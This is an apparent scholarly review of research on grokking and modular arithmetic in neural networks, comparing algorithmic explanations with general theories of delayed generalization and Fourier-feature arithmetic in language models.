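| The measured weights and the five key frequencies | The P = 113 network | Nearly every other network |
| The Clock | Mostly networks with strong attention | Logits that depend on the distance between a and b |
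| A few waves in a and b become waves in a + b | Clock, Pizza and recurrent networks | Stored answers, carrying digits |
| Overlapping exact or approximate cosets | Perhaps permutation networks too | Units with no regular pattern |
| Correct addition | Every network with a perfect score | Only wrong answers |

Each row of the table covers more networks than the row above it and constrains their weights less. In the bottom row, the networks share an algorithm only in a trivial sense, because all networks that add correctly compute the same function. McCracken and colleagues come close to this trivial claim when they place their algorithm at Marr's computational level. Their claim is more substantive at the algorithmic level, where it could be false.

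*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes a description at an intermediate level of detail. A pair of positions on two circles is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the correct answer is a position on one circle. The hypothesis is that different architectures approximate the same map from the torus to the circle through different intermediate steps. This description is more specific than saying that a network adds correctly, since it specifies the form of the inputs and outputs, but it does not determine most of what Zhong and colleagues measured.

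The way researchers label the numbers can also make networks look more different than they are. An earlier study of modular multiplication reported that transformers used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) instead analyses a trained transformer using waves over each number's discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed number must be raised to give that number. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so a Clock could handle both modular addition and modular multiplication.

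How much detail an explanation includes should depend on what it is meant to explain. In Craver's example, explaining a nerve impulse requires the voltage but not the position of each ion. The difference between Clock and Pizza matters for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong. It matters much less for explaining why an intact network generalizes, since both methods favour the correct answer for nearly every pair, and using several frequencies handles the exceptions. Computing restricted loss and excluded loss also requires knowing only the key frequencies, not which parts of the network do the multiplying. So the explanation of grokking can apply to any network that adds with a few waves, while the account of the attention heads applies to one network.

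### How reliable the reverse engineering was

The dispute over permutations took place under nearly ideal conditions. Both teams could test every input, the networks had one hidden layer, and the mathematics was well established. Stander and colleagues still concluded that it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions", and their own account later turned out to be incomplete too.

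The observations held up better than the algorithms people inferred from them. All 100 networks that Wu and colleagues examined had both the single-representation pattern and the coset pattern. The mistakes came from inferring a procedure from a pattern in the weights when more than one procedure fitted the same measurements. Both teams also had ablations that seemed to confirm their accounts.

Some of the evidence was also weaker than it looked. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the matrices for the combined permutation from the hidden units with almost no error. But they first isolated the part of the activity that varies in the way those matrices do, which largely guaranteed close agreement. The result shows that the information is present, but not that the network multiplied matrices to get it.

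This also limits what the progress measures can prove. Restricted and excluded loss worked for permutations because the network concentrates on a few representations, even though Chughtai and colleagues' account of how it uses them was incomplete. Similarly, the phases found in the P = 113 network are good evidence that the key frequencies matter, but they would probably look much the same if its hidden units used the Pizza algorithm at three of those frequencies.

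## Whether the delay can be explained without the algorithm

Grokking also occurs in models that have no rotations to learn, even some without a hidden layer. If the same causes produce the delay in those models and in the network with P = 113, the explanation of the delay may have little to do with how that network adds. On this pluralist reading, the explanation of the delay and the explanation of how the network adds are both correct, but they answer different questions and neither depends on the other.

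### A delay in a linear model

The simplest example is a model that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained such a model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher) with fixed random weights. Each input was a list of 1,000 random numbers. They counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below 0.001.

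If the training inputs happen to vary little in some direction, an error in the student's weights along that direction barely affects the training answers, so training corrects it slowly. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the same error has its full effect on them. Levi and colleagues show that after t steps each direction contributes roughly

ν e^(−4ηνt) to the training loss, and e^(−4ηνt) to the test loss,

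where η is the learning rate and ν is the variance of the training inputs in that direction. A direction with ν = 0.01 therefore adds a hundred times more to the test loss than to the training loss, and it takes a long time to fade from either.

The delay depends mainly on the number of inputs relative to the number of training examples. By these equations, with about 1,100 examples and a learning rate of 0.01, the student reaches 95 percent accuracy on the training examples after roughly 2,400 steps and on new examples after roughly 23,000. With 10,000 examples, the gap is only about 20 steps. With fewer examples than inputs, the training data contain no information about some directions, and the student never generalizes fully.

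Both losses fall smoothly, and nothing in the model changes abruptly when test accuracy jumps. Accuracy jumps because it measures only whether the error is below the cut-off. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this model is an artefact of how they define accuracy and involves no change from memorization to understanding.

That conclusion doesn't carry over to the P = 113 network, where the test loss itself stays high for around 10,000 epochs and then drops. But the linear model proves that test accuracy can rise long after training accuracy without a general rule replacing a stored list. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) also reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, and lengthens the delay by adding irrelevant inputs. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear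 regression with a penalty on squared weights.

### Lazy and rich training

A neural network can also change its internal features, and the most widely used general explanation of grokking relies on this. In lazy training the features barely change. If w₀ stands for the initial weights, the network's output stays close to

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

so the gradients at the start act as fixed features, and training only decides how to combine them. A lazy network is therefore a method with a fixed measure of similarity, the kind that Mohamadi and colleagues proved inefficient for modular addition. In rich training the features themselves change.

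Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network first fits its training data lazily, using features that don't suit the task, and generalizes once it has learned better ones. They expect a delay if the initial features fit the task badly, training starts out lazy, and there is enough data to generalize but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

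Kumar and colleagues' main example is a two-layer network that learns the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this function, while a network that learns features needs on the order of D. With a number of examples in between, the network can grok. It first fits a linear function to the data, which raises the test loss, and only later turns its weights toward the relevant direction. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the total size of the weights grew during training.

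They could also produce a delay by choosing the labels, in a task that involves nothing like an addition algorithm. For a set of random inputs, they ranked possible patterns of labels by how well the network's initial features fitted them. The network generalized at once on the best-fitting pattern, after a delay on the 70th, and never on the 100th.

Kumar and colleagues control laziness directly by multiplying the network's output by a constant. If the constant is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so the features hardly move. In the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied, changing the constant alone lengthened or shortened the delay, and at 0.15 the delay disappeared. *Position* (2025) concludes that grokking is a special case of poor initialization, which researchers can avoid by shrinking the initial weights or enlarging the target values.

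The transformer experiment strongly supports the pluralist reading because it controls the delay without using any knowledge of the network's algorithm, even though that algorithm is known. But it doesn't show that the early phase is strictly lazy. In the network He and colleagues studied, frequencies were already competing inside the hidden units during memorization, so the features had begun to change. Laziness seems to be a matter of degree. Kumar and colleagues also concede that they have no precise theory of how much data or time the transition takes.

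### When the transition comes

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved when the transition happens in one class of networks. Suppose the initial weights are s times their usual size and the weight decay is λ. For large s and small λ, the network behaves like a lazy model until shortly before the time

(ln s) / λ

Shortly after that time, its weights satisfy the basic mathematical conditions for having the largest margin for their size.

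While the weights are large, a slight change in their direction is enough to fit the training data. Weight decay shrinks the weights, keeping their size proportional to s e^(−λt), which falls to 1 at t = (ln s)/λ, the time in the formula. After that, a slight change is no longer enough, and the network has to reshape its features.

According to the formula, multiplying the weight decay by ten should cut the delay to a tenth. In Nanda and colleagues' transformers it cut the delay to about a seventh, which is fairly close for a theorem that covers neither transformers nor ReLU. Lyu and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 97. Training accuracy reached 100 percent within a million steps, but test accuracy stayed near chance until training had lasted about ten times as long. Larger initial weights or weaker decay postponed the jump in test accuracy. Without weight decay,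 the network still generalized perfectly in the end, but gradually.

The theorem also applies to tasks without anything like rotations. In one, the network had to fill in a 97-by-97 multiplication table from 5 percent of its entries. The early, lazy solution puts a zero in every missing cell, while the later one fills each cell with the product of a row number and a column number. Training loss fell within about ten steps, but test loss fell only after about a million.

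In another task, only three of 100,000 inputs mattered, and the network had 256 training examples. Training first produced a solution that spread its weight over many inputs and failed on new cases, and later one that relied on few inputs and got them all right. Lyu and colleagues then gave the same kind of network data on which the first kind of solution generalizes. Test accuracy started at 100 percent and later fell to nearly 50 percent, the accuracy of guessing between two answers. They call this misgrokking. The transition from lazy to rich training therefore replaces one solution with another, and the task determines which one generalizes.

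### A kernel machine that groks modular addition

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, kept modular arithmetic but did without the neural network and gradient descent. Their system, called a Recursive Feature Machine, repeats three steps:

- It fits a kernel machine exactly to the training data. A kernel machine predicts the answer to a new case from its similarity to the training cases.
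- It measures which directions in the input have the most influence on the predictions.
- It rescales the inputs to emphasize those directions, which changes which cases count as similar.

With p = 61, the training loss was zero in every round. For about the first eight rounds, test accuracy was close to zero and test loss was constant. Then test accuracy rose sharply to 100 percent. Since the test loss was also flat before the jump, the jump isn't an artefact of the accuracy measure, unlike the one in the linear model. There was also no weight decay to remove a stored list, and the training loss could not have indicated the change.

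However, this example of grokking involves an algorithm much like the transformer's. The matrix that rescales the inputs gradually developed stripes, so its entry for a pair of numbers depends only on their difference modulo p (or, in some cases, their sum). Mallinar and colleagues give theoretical evidence that a kernel machine with such features carries out Fourier multiplication. Their study shows that grokking on this task doesn't require a neural network, but leaves open whether it requires the algorithm.

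Mallinar and colleagues also found some of the best evidence that knowing the structure of the solution helps to explain the delay. They measured how far the matrix was from perfect stripes, and this distance shrank steadily while the test loss did not change. For multiplication, they could see the stripes only after ordering the numbers by their discrete logarithms. They then gave random striped features to an ordinary kernel machine, which learned modular arithmetic easily. Neural networks trained on inputs transformed in the same way needed far less time. These experiments shortened the delay by supplying only the solution's circular symmetry, since the stripes were otherwise random.

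### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete inside the network. A circuit here is any internal mechanism that turns inputs into logits. Both circuits get the training examples right. For each one, the pressure toward larger logits and the effect of weight decay balance at some point.

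A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. When two circuits fit the training data equally well, training can lower the combined penalty by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking follows if the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorizes first, and then the generalizing circuit gradually replaces the memorizing one.

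Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation that replaced both circuits with fixed lookup tables. One, the general table, held the right answer for every case. The other held right answers for the training cases and wrong ones for the rest. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed to the logits. With all the ingredients present, the simulation grokked. When they made the general table less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables were learned equally quickly, there was no delay.

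The account doesn't depend on how the generalizing circuit computes its answers, since a lookup table can replace the rotations. It uses only the fact that the circuit is general, how much weight it takes and how fast it forms. It doesn't explain why the circuit forms slowly. Varma and colleagues list this among their open puzzles, along with the very steep rise in the delay as the training set shrinks.

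### What happens when the data are cut

A stored list needs more weight with every added example, while the rotations do not, so which circuit is more efficient should depend on the size of the training set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rotations need a total squared weight of 900 to give every correct answer a certain lead, and a stored list needs 0.6 per example. The list then needs less squared weight below 1,500 examples, and the rotations need less above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

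"Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency" measured how large the weights of the memorizing and generalizing circuits had to be to produce the same logits for addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights when there were more examples, as expected. The weights that the generalizing circuit needed did not depend on the number of examples. To isolate that circuit, the paper used only networks in which more than 95 percent of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric terms. The competition between the circuits can be explained without the algorithm, but the paper used the algorithm to test that explanation.

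Varma and colleagues' account also led to a surprising prediction, which they call ungrokking. If a network that has learned to generalize is trained further on a set smaller than the critical size, memorization becomes the more efficient solution and the network should return to it. They trained transformers on the whole addition table and then on a small part of it. Below a certain training set size, test accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero, even though the network had seen no new examples that could have overwritten the old ones. As they had also predicted, the crossover came at the same size for different strengths of weight decay, because decay penalizes both circuits alike. They found the same pattern on many other tasks.

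Near the critical size, the two circuits might be evenly matched, which would leave test accuracy at an intermediate level. Varma and colleagues looked for this in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six showed it clearly, including one that settled at 83 percent. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

These results suggest a different reading of two of Nanda and colleagues' failures. Their networks with P = 113 had not generalized after 40,000 epochs of training on 20 percent of the pairs. That is about 2,550 examples, more than in any of the 200 runs, so those networks probably needed more time. The network with P = 53 generalized only with stronger weight decay. If the critical size doesn't depend on decay, the rotations were already the more efficient solution under the standard decay, and training may have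 been too slow to reach them.

Ungrokking is the most impressive prediction in this literature, because few people would have expected it from the training curves. The prediction relies on weight decay, and Varma and colleagues name this reliance as the biggest limitation of their account. They suspect that other features of training also favour the generalizing circuit and that the effects add up.

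### Whether grokking needs weight decay

Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or a substitute, but Gromov's grokked without either, and so did Kumar and colleagues' networks on addition modulo 23. In both cases the weights grew as the network generalized. Lyu and colleagues also argue against explaining generalization by the size of the weights alone. In many common networks, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the size of the logits but not their order, so weights of any overall size can give the same answers.

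Vimal Thilak and colleagues suggested in 2022 that grokking without weight decay comes from "slingshots", recurring instabilities of adaptive training methods in which the loss spikes and the weights grow quickly. Slingshots can't be the general cause, because Kumar and colleagues observed grokking under plain gradient descent, which is not an adaptive method. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) describes a solvable model that groks without slingshots, regularization or numerical errors. The spikes may come from low-precision arithmetic, according to the title of *Grokking or glitching?*, a paper cited in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026).

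Precision also helps explain why many networks fail to grok without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* points to rounding in the calculation of the loss. In the usual 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1. Once the correct logit exceeds all the others by roughly 16, rounding removes the wrong answers from the sum of exponentials. The loss on that example and the gradient for the correct answer then become exactly zero. If this happens to enough examples, learning stops.

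Networks reach this point because, after they have fitted the training data, they can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all their logits. This doesn't change any answer. The researchers, Prieto and colleagues, tested the explanation in several ways:

- Calculating the loss with 64-bit numbers postponed the breakdown and let test accuracy rise further, while 16-bit numbers brought it forward.
- Setting the gradient for the correct answer to zero by hand stopped generalization in much the same way.
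- Replacing the exponentials with a function that grows more slowly produced grokking without weight decay on 40 percent of the pairs modulo 113. With the usual loss, the same network had stayed at chance.
- Removing the part of each update that only scales up the logits led to quick generalization with almost no delay.

In Nanda and colleagues' run without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggested that decay is needed to build the rotations. Prieto and colleagues' explanation suggests that decay may instead be needed to keep the logits small enough for learning to continue, although they did not reanalyse that run. Their explanation would also account for part of the disagreement between studies. Gromov's study and that of Kumar and colleagues used squared error, which sets fixed target values for the logits, so scaling them up without limit would raise the loss.

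Prieto and colleagues also replaced the one-hot inputs with 14 random binary digits per number, and training and test accuracy then rose together. They conclude that an explanation of the delay should focus more on how training proceeds after the network has fitted the data and less on modular arithmetic. The experiment shows that the addition table alone doesn't cause the delay, but they don't report which algorithm the network used with the new inputs.

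In results from 2026, weight decay still plays a large role in some settings. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* describes networks trained on 80 percent of the table, with a tenth of the training answers replaced by random ones.

| Weight decay | Correct training answers | Random training answers | Unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Learned | Memorized | All wrong |
| 0.0001 | Learned | Memorized | Nearly all right |
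| 0.0005 | Learned | Ignored | Generalizes well |
| 0.001 | Training does not converge | Training does not converge | Training does not converge |

Grokking therefore does not always require regularization. Weight decay can make grokking possible in a particular setting, and it often makes the change earlier and sharper. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the move from lazy to rich training. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between the size of the weights and the delay as still unclear.

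### Joining or division of labour

Defenders of the joined account can reply that a general theory explains why there is a delay, but knowing the algorithm lets researchers identify what was delayed and measure it. Computing restricted loss, for example, requires knowing the key frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* similarly divides earlier research into studies of when and why networks generalize and studies of the circuits they end up with.

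So far this is a division of labour, and the pluralist reading seems right about much of it. Researchers have changed the delay by altering the output scale, the initial weights, the weight decay, the numerical precision and the input encoding, all without using the rotations. Bickle asked whether anyone needs the intermediate level, and researchers have not needed it for most successful predictions about timing.

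The general theories, however, predict that one solution will replace another but can't predict whether the new one will be correct without information about the task. Misgrokking illustrates this, as do the irregular tables that Gu and colleagues used, which similar networks memorized without ever generalizing. Lyu and colleagues' theorem leaves open what the new solution will be. For modular addition, Morwani and colleagues' theorem shows that the solution with the largest margin consists of waves, but it rests on different assumptions, so the two theorems don't form a single proof.

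Explaining the delay requires only two facts about the algorithm, that the rotations work for every pair and that they don't need larger weights as the number of examples grows.

The size of the weights is also a point on which the two explanations could have contradicted each other, since weight decay can favour the rotations in the P = 113 network only if they need smaller weights than a memorised list of about 3,830 answers. Varma and colleagues found that this becomes true above a critical training-set size, which they put below 1,500 examples, so it is true here. The explanations are therefore joined in the sense of Craver's mosaic, but only on this point and a few others like it.

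A closer connection would help explain the length of the delay, which Nanda and colleagues could not predict from one random start to another. Varma and colleagues found that the efficiency of generalizing circuits varied considerably between runs, and they suspect that some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others. Someone could calculate the efficiency of each set from the formula for the logits and check whether networks with more efficient sets generalize sooner. If they do, the algorithm would help explain why the delay is longer in some runs than in others.

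## Whether the explanation carries over to larger tasks and language models

The algorithm, the training phases and the method each need separate evidence that they carry over to language models. A language model could add by rotation without having grokked, or grok something that has nothing to do with rotations. Even if it used a different mechanism and learned it without delay, researchers could still apply Nanda and colleagues' method of working out what the finished network computes and then measuring how much of that is present earlier in training.

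### Adding more than two numbers

The smallest change to the original task is to add k numbers modulo p instead of two. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended Morwani and colleagues' margin theorem to this case. Their network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit raises its total input to the power k, where the original theorem used squares. With at least 2^(2k−2) × (p − 1) hidden units, the solution with the largest margin again has one frequency per unit, with every frequency used by at least one unit. Each unit's input phases also add up to its output phase.

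The number of units comes from the trigonometric identities. Writing cos(w(a₁ + … + aₖ − c)) in terms of separate waves takes 2^k products, and forming each product takes 2^(k−1) units. For p = 113, that means 448 units for two numbers, 1,792 for three and 28,672 for five. The proof shows only that this many units are enough. Li, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that fewer might do, so the number needed may grow more slowly.

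They also trained a network with 2,944 hidden units to add four numbers modulo 47, on half of the 4.9 million possible cases. Each unit ended up with almost all its strength at one frequency, and the units were spread nearly evenly over the frequencies. In one-layer transformers that added four numbers modulo 31, the attention weights formed waves too.

The evidence about grokking is weaker. Li, Liang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 97, three modulo 31, four modulo 11 and five modulo 5, each on half of the cases. All four networks grokked, but the effect weakened as the number of inputs grew. The researchers suggest that a harder function takes longer to fit, which leaves a smaller gap between fitting the training set and generalizing.

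This experiment changes too much at once, because it reduces the modulus as it adds inputs. The moduli were chosen to keep the number of cases roughly equal, but that number ranges from 3,125 to 29,791. A random guess is right one time in 97 in the first setting and one time in five in the last. Each number also appears in a given position in about 48 training examples when there are two inputs, and in more than 300 in the other settings. Nanda and colleagues had already found that more data can remove the delay in generalization when the task stays the same. The smaller moduli may therefore explain the weaker grokking just as well as the extra inputs do.

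### Measures for other operations

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, kept two inputs and changed the operation. They trained one-layer transformers on subtraction, multiplication and various polynomials modulo 97, and followed two measures of the lookup table:

- Fourier Frequency Density is the share of sine and cosine components that are more than half as strong as the strongest of their kind. It falls when a table concentrates on a few frequencies.
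- Fourier Coefficient Ratio divides the weaker of the sine and cosine at each frequency by the stronger, and averages the results. It falls when a table favours one of the two.

When a network learned addition, the density fell and the ratio stayed high. When it learned multiplication, the density stayed at its maximum and the ratio fell. Both measures fell for ab + b, which involves both operations. Someone who used only the density would have seen no progress in a network that was learning to multiply.

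Discrete logarithms can explain most of this. A network that multiplies by adding logarithms needs waves over the logarithms in its lookup table. If someone analyses such a wave with the numbers in their usual order, a standard result of number theory says that it will be equally strong at every frequency except zero. If its frequency over the logarithms is even, it also has the same value for n and −n, so it contains only cosines. If the frequency is odd, it contains only sines. The network may therefore have concentrated on a few frequencies after all, in an order that the density can't detect. (This doesn't explain why Furuta and colleagues found mostly cosines.)

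These measures differ from restricted loss because Furuta and colleagues took them from patterns in the weights and, as they concede, could not derive the algorithm for most operations. The measures also turned at almost the same time as test accuracy levelled off, so they gave little early warning.

The same experiments help show which tasks permit grokking. Networks trained on 30 percent of the pairs learned a² + b² and (a + b)² but not a² + ab + b², which needed 80 percent. Furuta and colleagues attribute the difference to factorization, but a² + ab + b² does factor modulo 97, as (a − 35b)(a − 61b). Gromov's formula suggests a better explanation. For a² + b² and (a + b)², a network can transform each number separately, add the results once and relabel the sum. But a² + ab + b² is a product of two different sums, which seems to need two additions and then a multiplication. This explanation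 fits most of the results, although some operations that need only one addition, such as 2a + b, also required more than 30 percent of the pairs.

### Moving trained parts into new networks

Furuta and colleagues also froze parts of networks that had already grokked and put them into new networks that had to learn another operation. They moved the lookup table in some experiments and the attention heads and hidden layer in others. When they moved the heads and hidden layer, the new network had to learn its own lookup table and output weights.

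Moving lookup tables between addition and subtraction helped in both directions. Tables from these two tasks didn't help with multiplication, even when the training set held 90 percent of the pairs, and tables from multiplication didn't help with addition or subtraction. Moving the middle layers between addition and multiplication, however, sped up learning in both directions.

We would expect this pattern if the network computes with rotations. Addition and subtraction need the numbers in their usual order around the circle, while multiplication needs them ordered by logarithm. With the right arrangement, adding and multiplying both combine two rotations, so the same middle layers can do either. This result is better evidence for a shared algorithm than similar-looking weights, because the frozen layers have to work on the new task.

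Networks could grok even with a frozen lookup table of random values, which worked better for multiplication than a table trained on addition. This is probably because 97 random vectors of length 128 almost always point in independent directions, so later layers can recover any arrangement of the numbers from them. Training on addition shrinks most of those directions almost to zero.

Most earlier interventions on training changed the weight decay or the amount of data to see which parts formed. The transplants instead change the parts before training to see whether the network generalizes. For example, networks trained from scratch on 2a + b needed half of the pairs, but those given a lookup table from addition needed only 30 percent. Someone who knew the algorithm could have predicted which table would help, and a joined explanation should provide this kind of link between parts and training.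 However, they still couldn't estimate from the algorithm how much a transplant would help.

A failed transplant is harder to interpret. Middle layers trained on subtraction failed even when the new network had to learn subtraction again from the same random seed. The algorithm suited the task, so the new network must have failed to find a lookup table and output weights that fitted the frozen layers. Layers trained on addition may have failed on subtraction for a simpler reason. Both numbers share one lookup table, so the network can't reverse the direction of b without also reversing a.

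Middle layers trained on addition also worked for (a + b)² but not for (a + b)³, although both need only one addition. Cubing modulo 97 gives up to three different sums the same answer, and the frozen layers may have had too few frequencies to handle that. Furuta and colleagues conclude that two operations can have similar formulas and still not share useful parts.

Two papers report the same waves when modular addition is part of a larger task. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small model has to combine addition with another step. Its second hidden layer does the adding, and the inputs to that layer's units closely match the sum of two waves, one in each number. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trains models on modular addition and subtraction in several artificial languages. Five Fourier components were enough to preserve each solution, and performance depended on them. According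 to the paper, such components are not expected when the task is to find the larger of two numbers, because that answer depends on order rather than on a sum.

### How language models add

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found waves in GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model has no obvious need for circles. After they trained the model further on short word problems that add two numbers of up to 260, it got 99.7 percent of new problems right.

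To add 15 and 93, the model combines long-period waves, which favour answers near 108, with short-period waves, which favour answers that have the right remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. The long waves are too flat to separate 108 from 107, and the short ones can't separate 108 from 98, but together they single out 108.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by removing waves from the attention heads, the hidden layers, or both. The table shows the remaining accuracy in percent.

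| Waves removed | From attention | From hidden layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short periods, up to about 10 | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

The model also made the predicted kinds of mistakes. Without long waves in the hidden layers, it was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention heads, it was off by less than 6. This evidence is comparable to that from the ablations of the P = 113 network, and it comes from a model thousands of times larger.

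The waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design from scratch on the sums, it reached 94.4 percent accuracy without strong waves. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54 percent, but with a frozen lookup table from a pretrained model it reached 100 percent in all five runs. As in Furuta and colleagues' experiments, supplying one good part made the rest much easier to learn.

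Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without further training. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5 percent of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number as a point on a helix combining a straight line with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

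Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with a different first number and then replacing its internal state for that number. Inserting the real state for the original number raised the logit of the original answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and inserting a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. But for integer division and multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic statistical summary of the same size.

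They then followed the computation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for a and b together at the last symbol. The hidden layers from 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later hidden layers turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the Clock. But they could not isolate how the separate helices become a helix for a + b, the step where the Clock and the Pizza differ. Their evidence supports the broader description, in which waves in a and b become waves in a + b. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for a + b had less influence than in the other two models.

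### Waves or a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. In this bag, each hidden unit follows a simple rule. One unit, for example, responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, many such units each raise the logit of 158 a little.

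In Llama3-8B, about 200 units in each of the middle and late layers were enough to account for most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 percent of these units into types of rule they had defined by hand. Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off the units that matched a particular problem hurt performance far more than switching off the same number of other units.

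Much of this is compatible with the helix. A unit that responds when the first number is even follows a wave with period 2, and a unit that responds to a range follows part of a long wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to about 4,600 important units in GPT-J, and the fitted versions performed roughly 75 percent as well as the real ones. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they were probably describing many of the same units.

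Simple rules in single units don't rule out an algorithm either. Each hidden unit in the P = 113 network also supports many wrong answers, and the network adds correctly because the phases of its units are balanced, which makes the errors cancel. The algorithm and bag-of-heuristics accounts disagree about how the units combine, since only an algorithm requires definite relations between them. Researchers could check whether the units at each period have evenly spread phases, and whether their output phases match their input phases, as they do in the small networks. These checks would distinguish the two accounts better than another count of units with recognizable patterns.

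The heuristics seem to describe arithmetic as a whole better than the helix does. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations and found that about 45 percent of the important units for each operation were unique to it. This result resembles the patchwork Freeborn expects from large networks. But for addition alone, the helix accounts for more of the computation than one would expect if the heuristics were unrelated.

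A model may also combine several methods. *Close enough?* (2026) cites work by Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even in models that read a three-digit number as a single symbol. It also cites evidence that a model's accuracy depends on how closely its representation of the answer follows sine waves.

### Strong waves without a usable structure

A strong wave in a lookup table may have no function. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model tested and in much older systems for representing words. The same peaks appear without any model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

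They trained models of about 300 million weights on the same text and tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from each model's lookup table. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 on a transformer's table. It did no better than chance on the table of an LSTM, an older recurrent design, although the LSTM's wave at period 10 was stronger. A wave with period 10 means that numbers ending in 3 differ on average from numbers ending in 4, but if the numbers ending in 3 also differ greatly among themselves, the groups overlap and the classifier can't separate them.

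Fu and colleagues count Nanda and colleagues among the researchers who inferred too much from such peaks. That seems unfair, because Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies and examined how the network reads out its answer. But the criticism applies to progress measures that use only the lookup table, such as the Gini coefficient or Furuta and colleagues' density. In a language model, such a measure could rise because round numbers are common in text, before the model can do anything with them. Restricted loss is safer because it depends on the model's answers.

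Fu and colleagues also trained models from scratch on addition and found that what the models learn depends on how numbers are split into symbols. When a long number is split into three-digit symbols, the model has to produce each part of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, and it develops circles. When the whole answer is one symbol, whether the model develops circles depends on the training method. Ordinary addition can therefore contain modular addition, and the original explanation is most likely to apply in those cases.

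### Grokking during pretraining

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights whose developers published versions from throughout its training. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each input.

Language models see most of their training text only once, so the usual comparison of training and test accuracy doesn't work. Li, Fan and Zhou compared ten versions of the model. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed near its final value. They measured generalization by accuracy on benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and college chemistry, after briefly training each version to follow instructions. Then they grouped the texts by when the model memorized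 them and the questions by when its answers became permanently correct, and matched groups with similar content.

In the matched groups, accuracy jumped well after the training loss had levelled off. Li, Fan and Zhou call this local grokking, because the jumps came at different times for different groups. They found no single delayed jump for the whole model.

This is probably a different phenomenon from grokking on modular addition, where the training and test cases come from one table and the same loss applies to both. Here, the loss measures next-word prediction, while the accuracy measures question answering. A low loss on a text also doesn't prove memorization, since the model can reach it before it has seen the text. Li, Fan and Zhou accept that earlier studies might have called this generalization. Much of the pattern also results from how the questions are grouped. If questions are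 selected because the model answers them correctly from a certain version onward, accuracy on that group has to reach 100 percent by that version.

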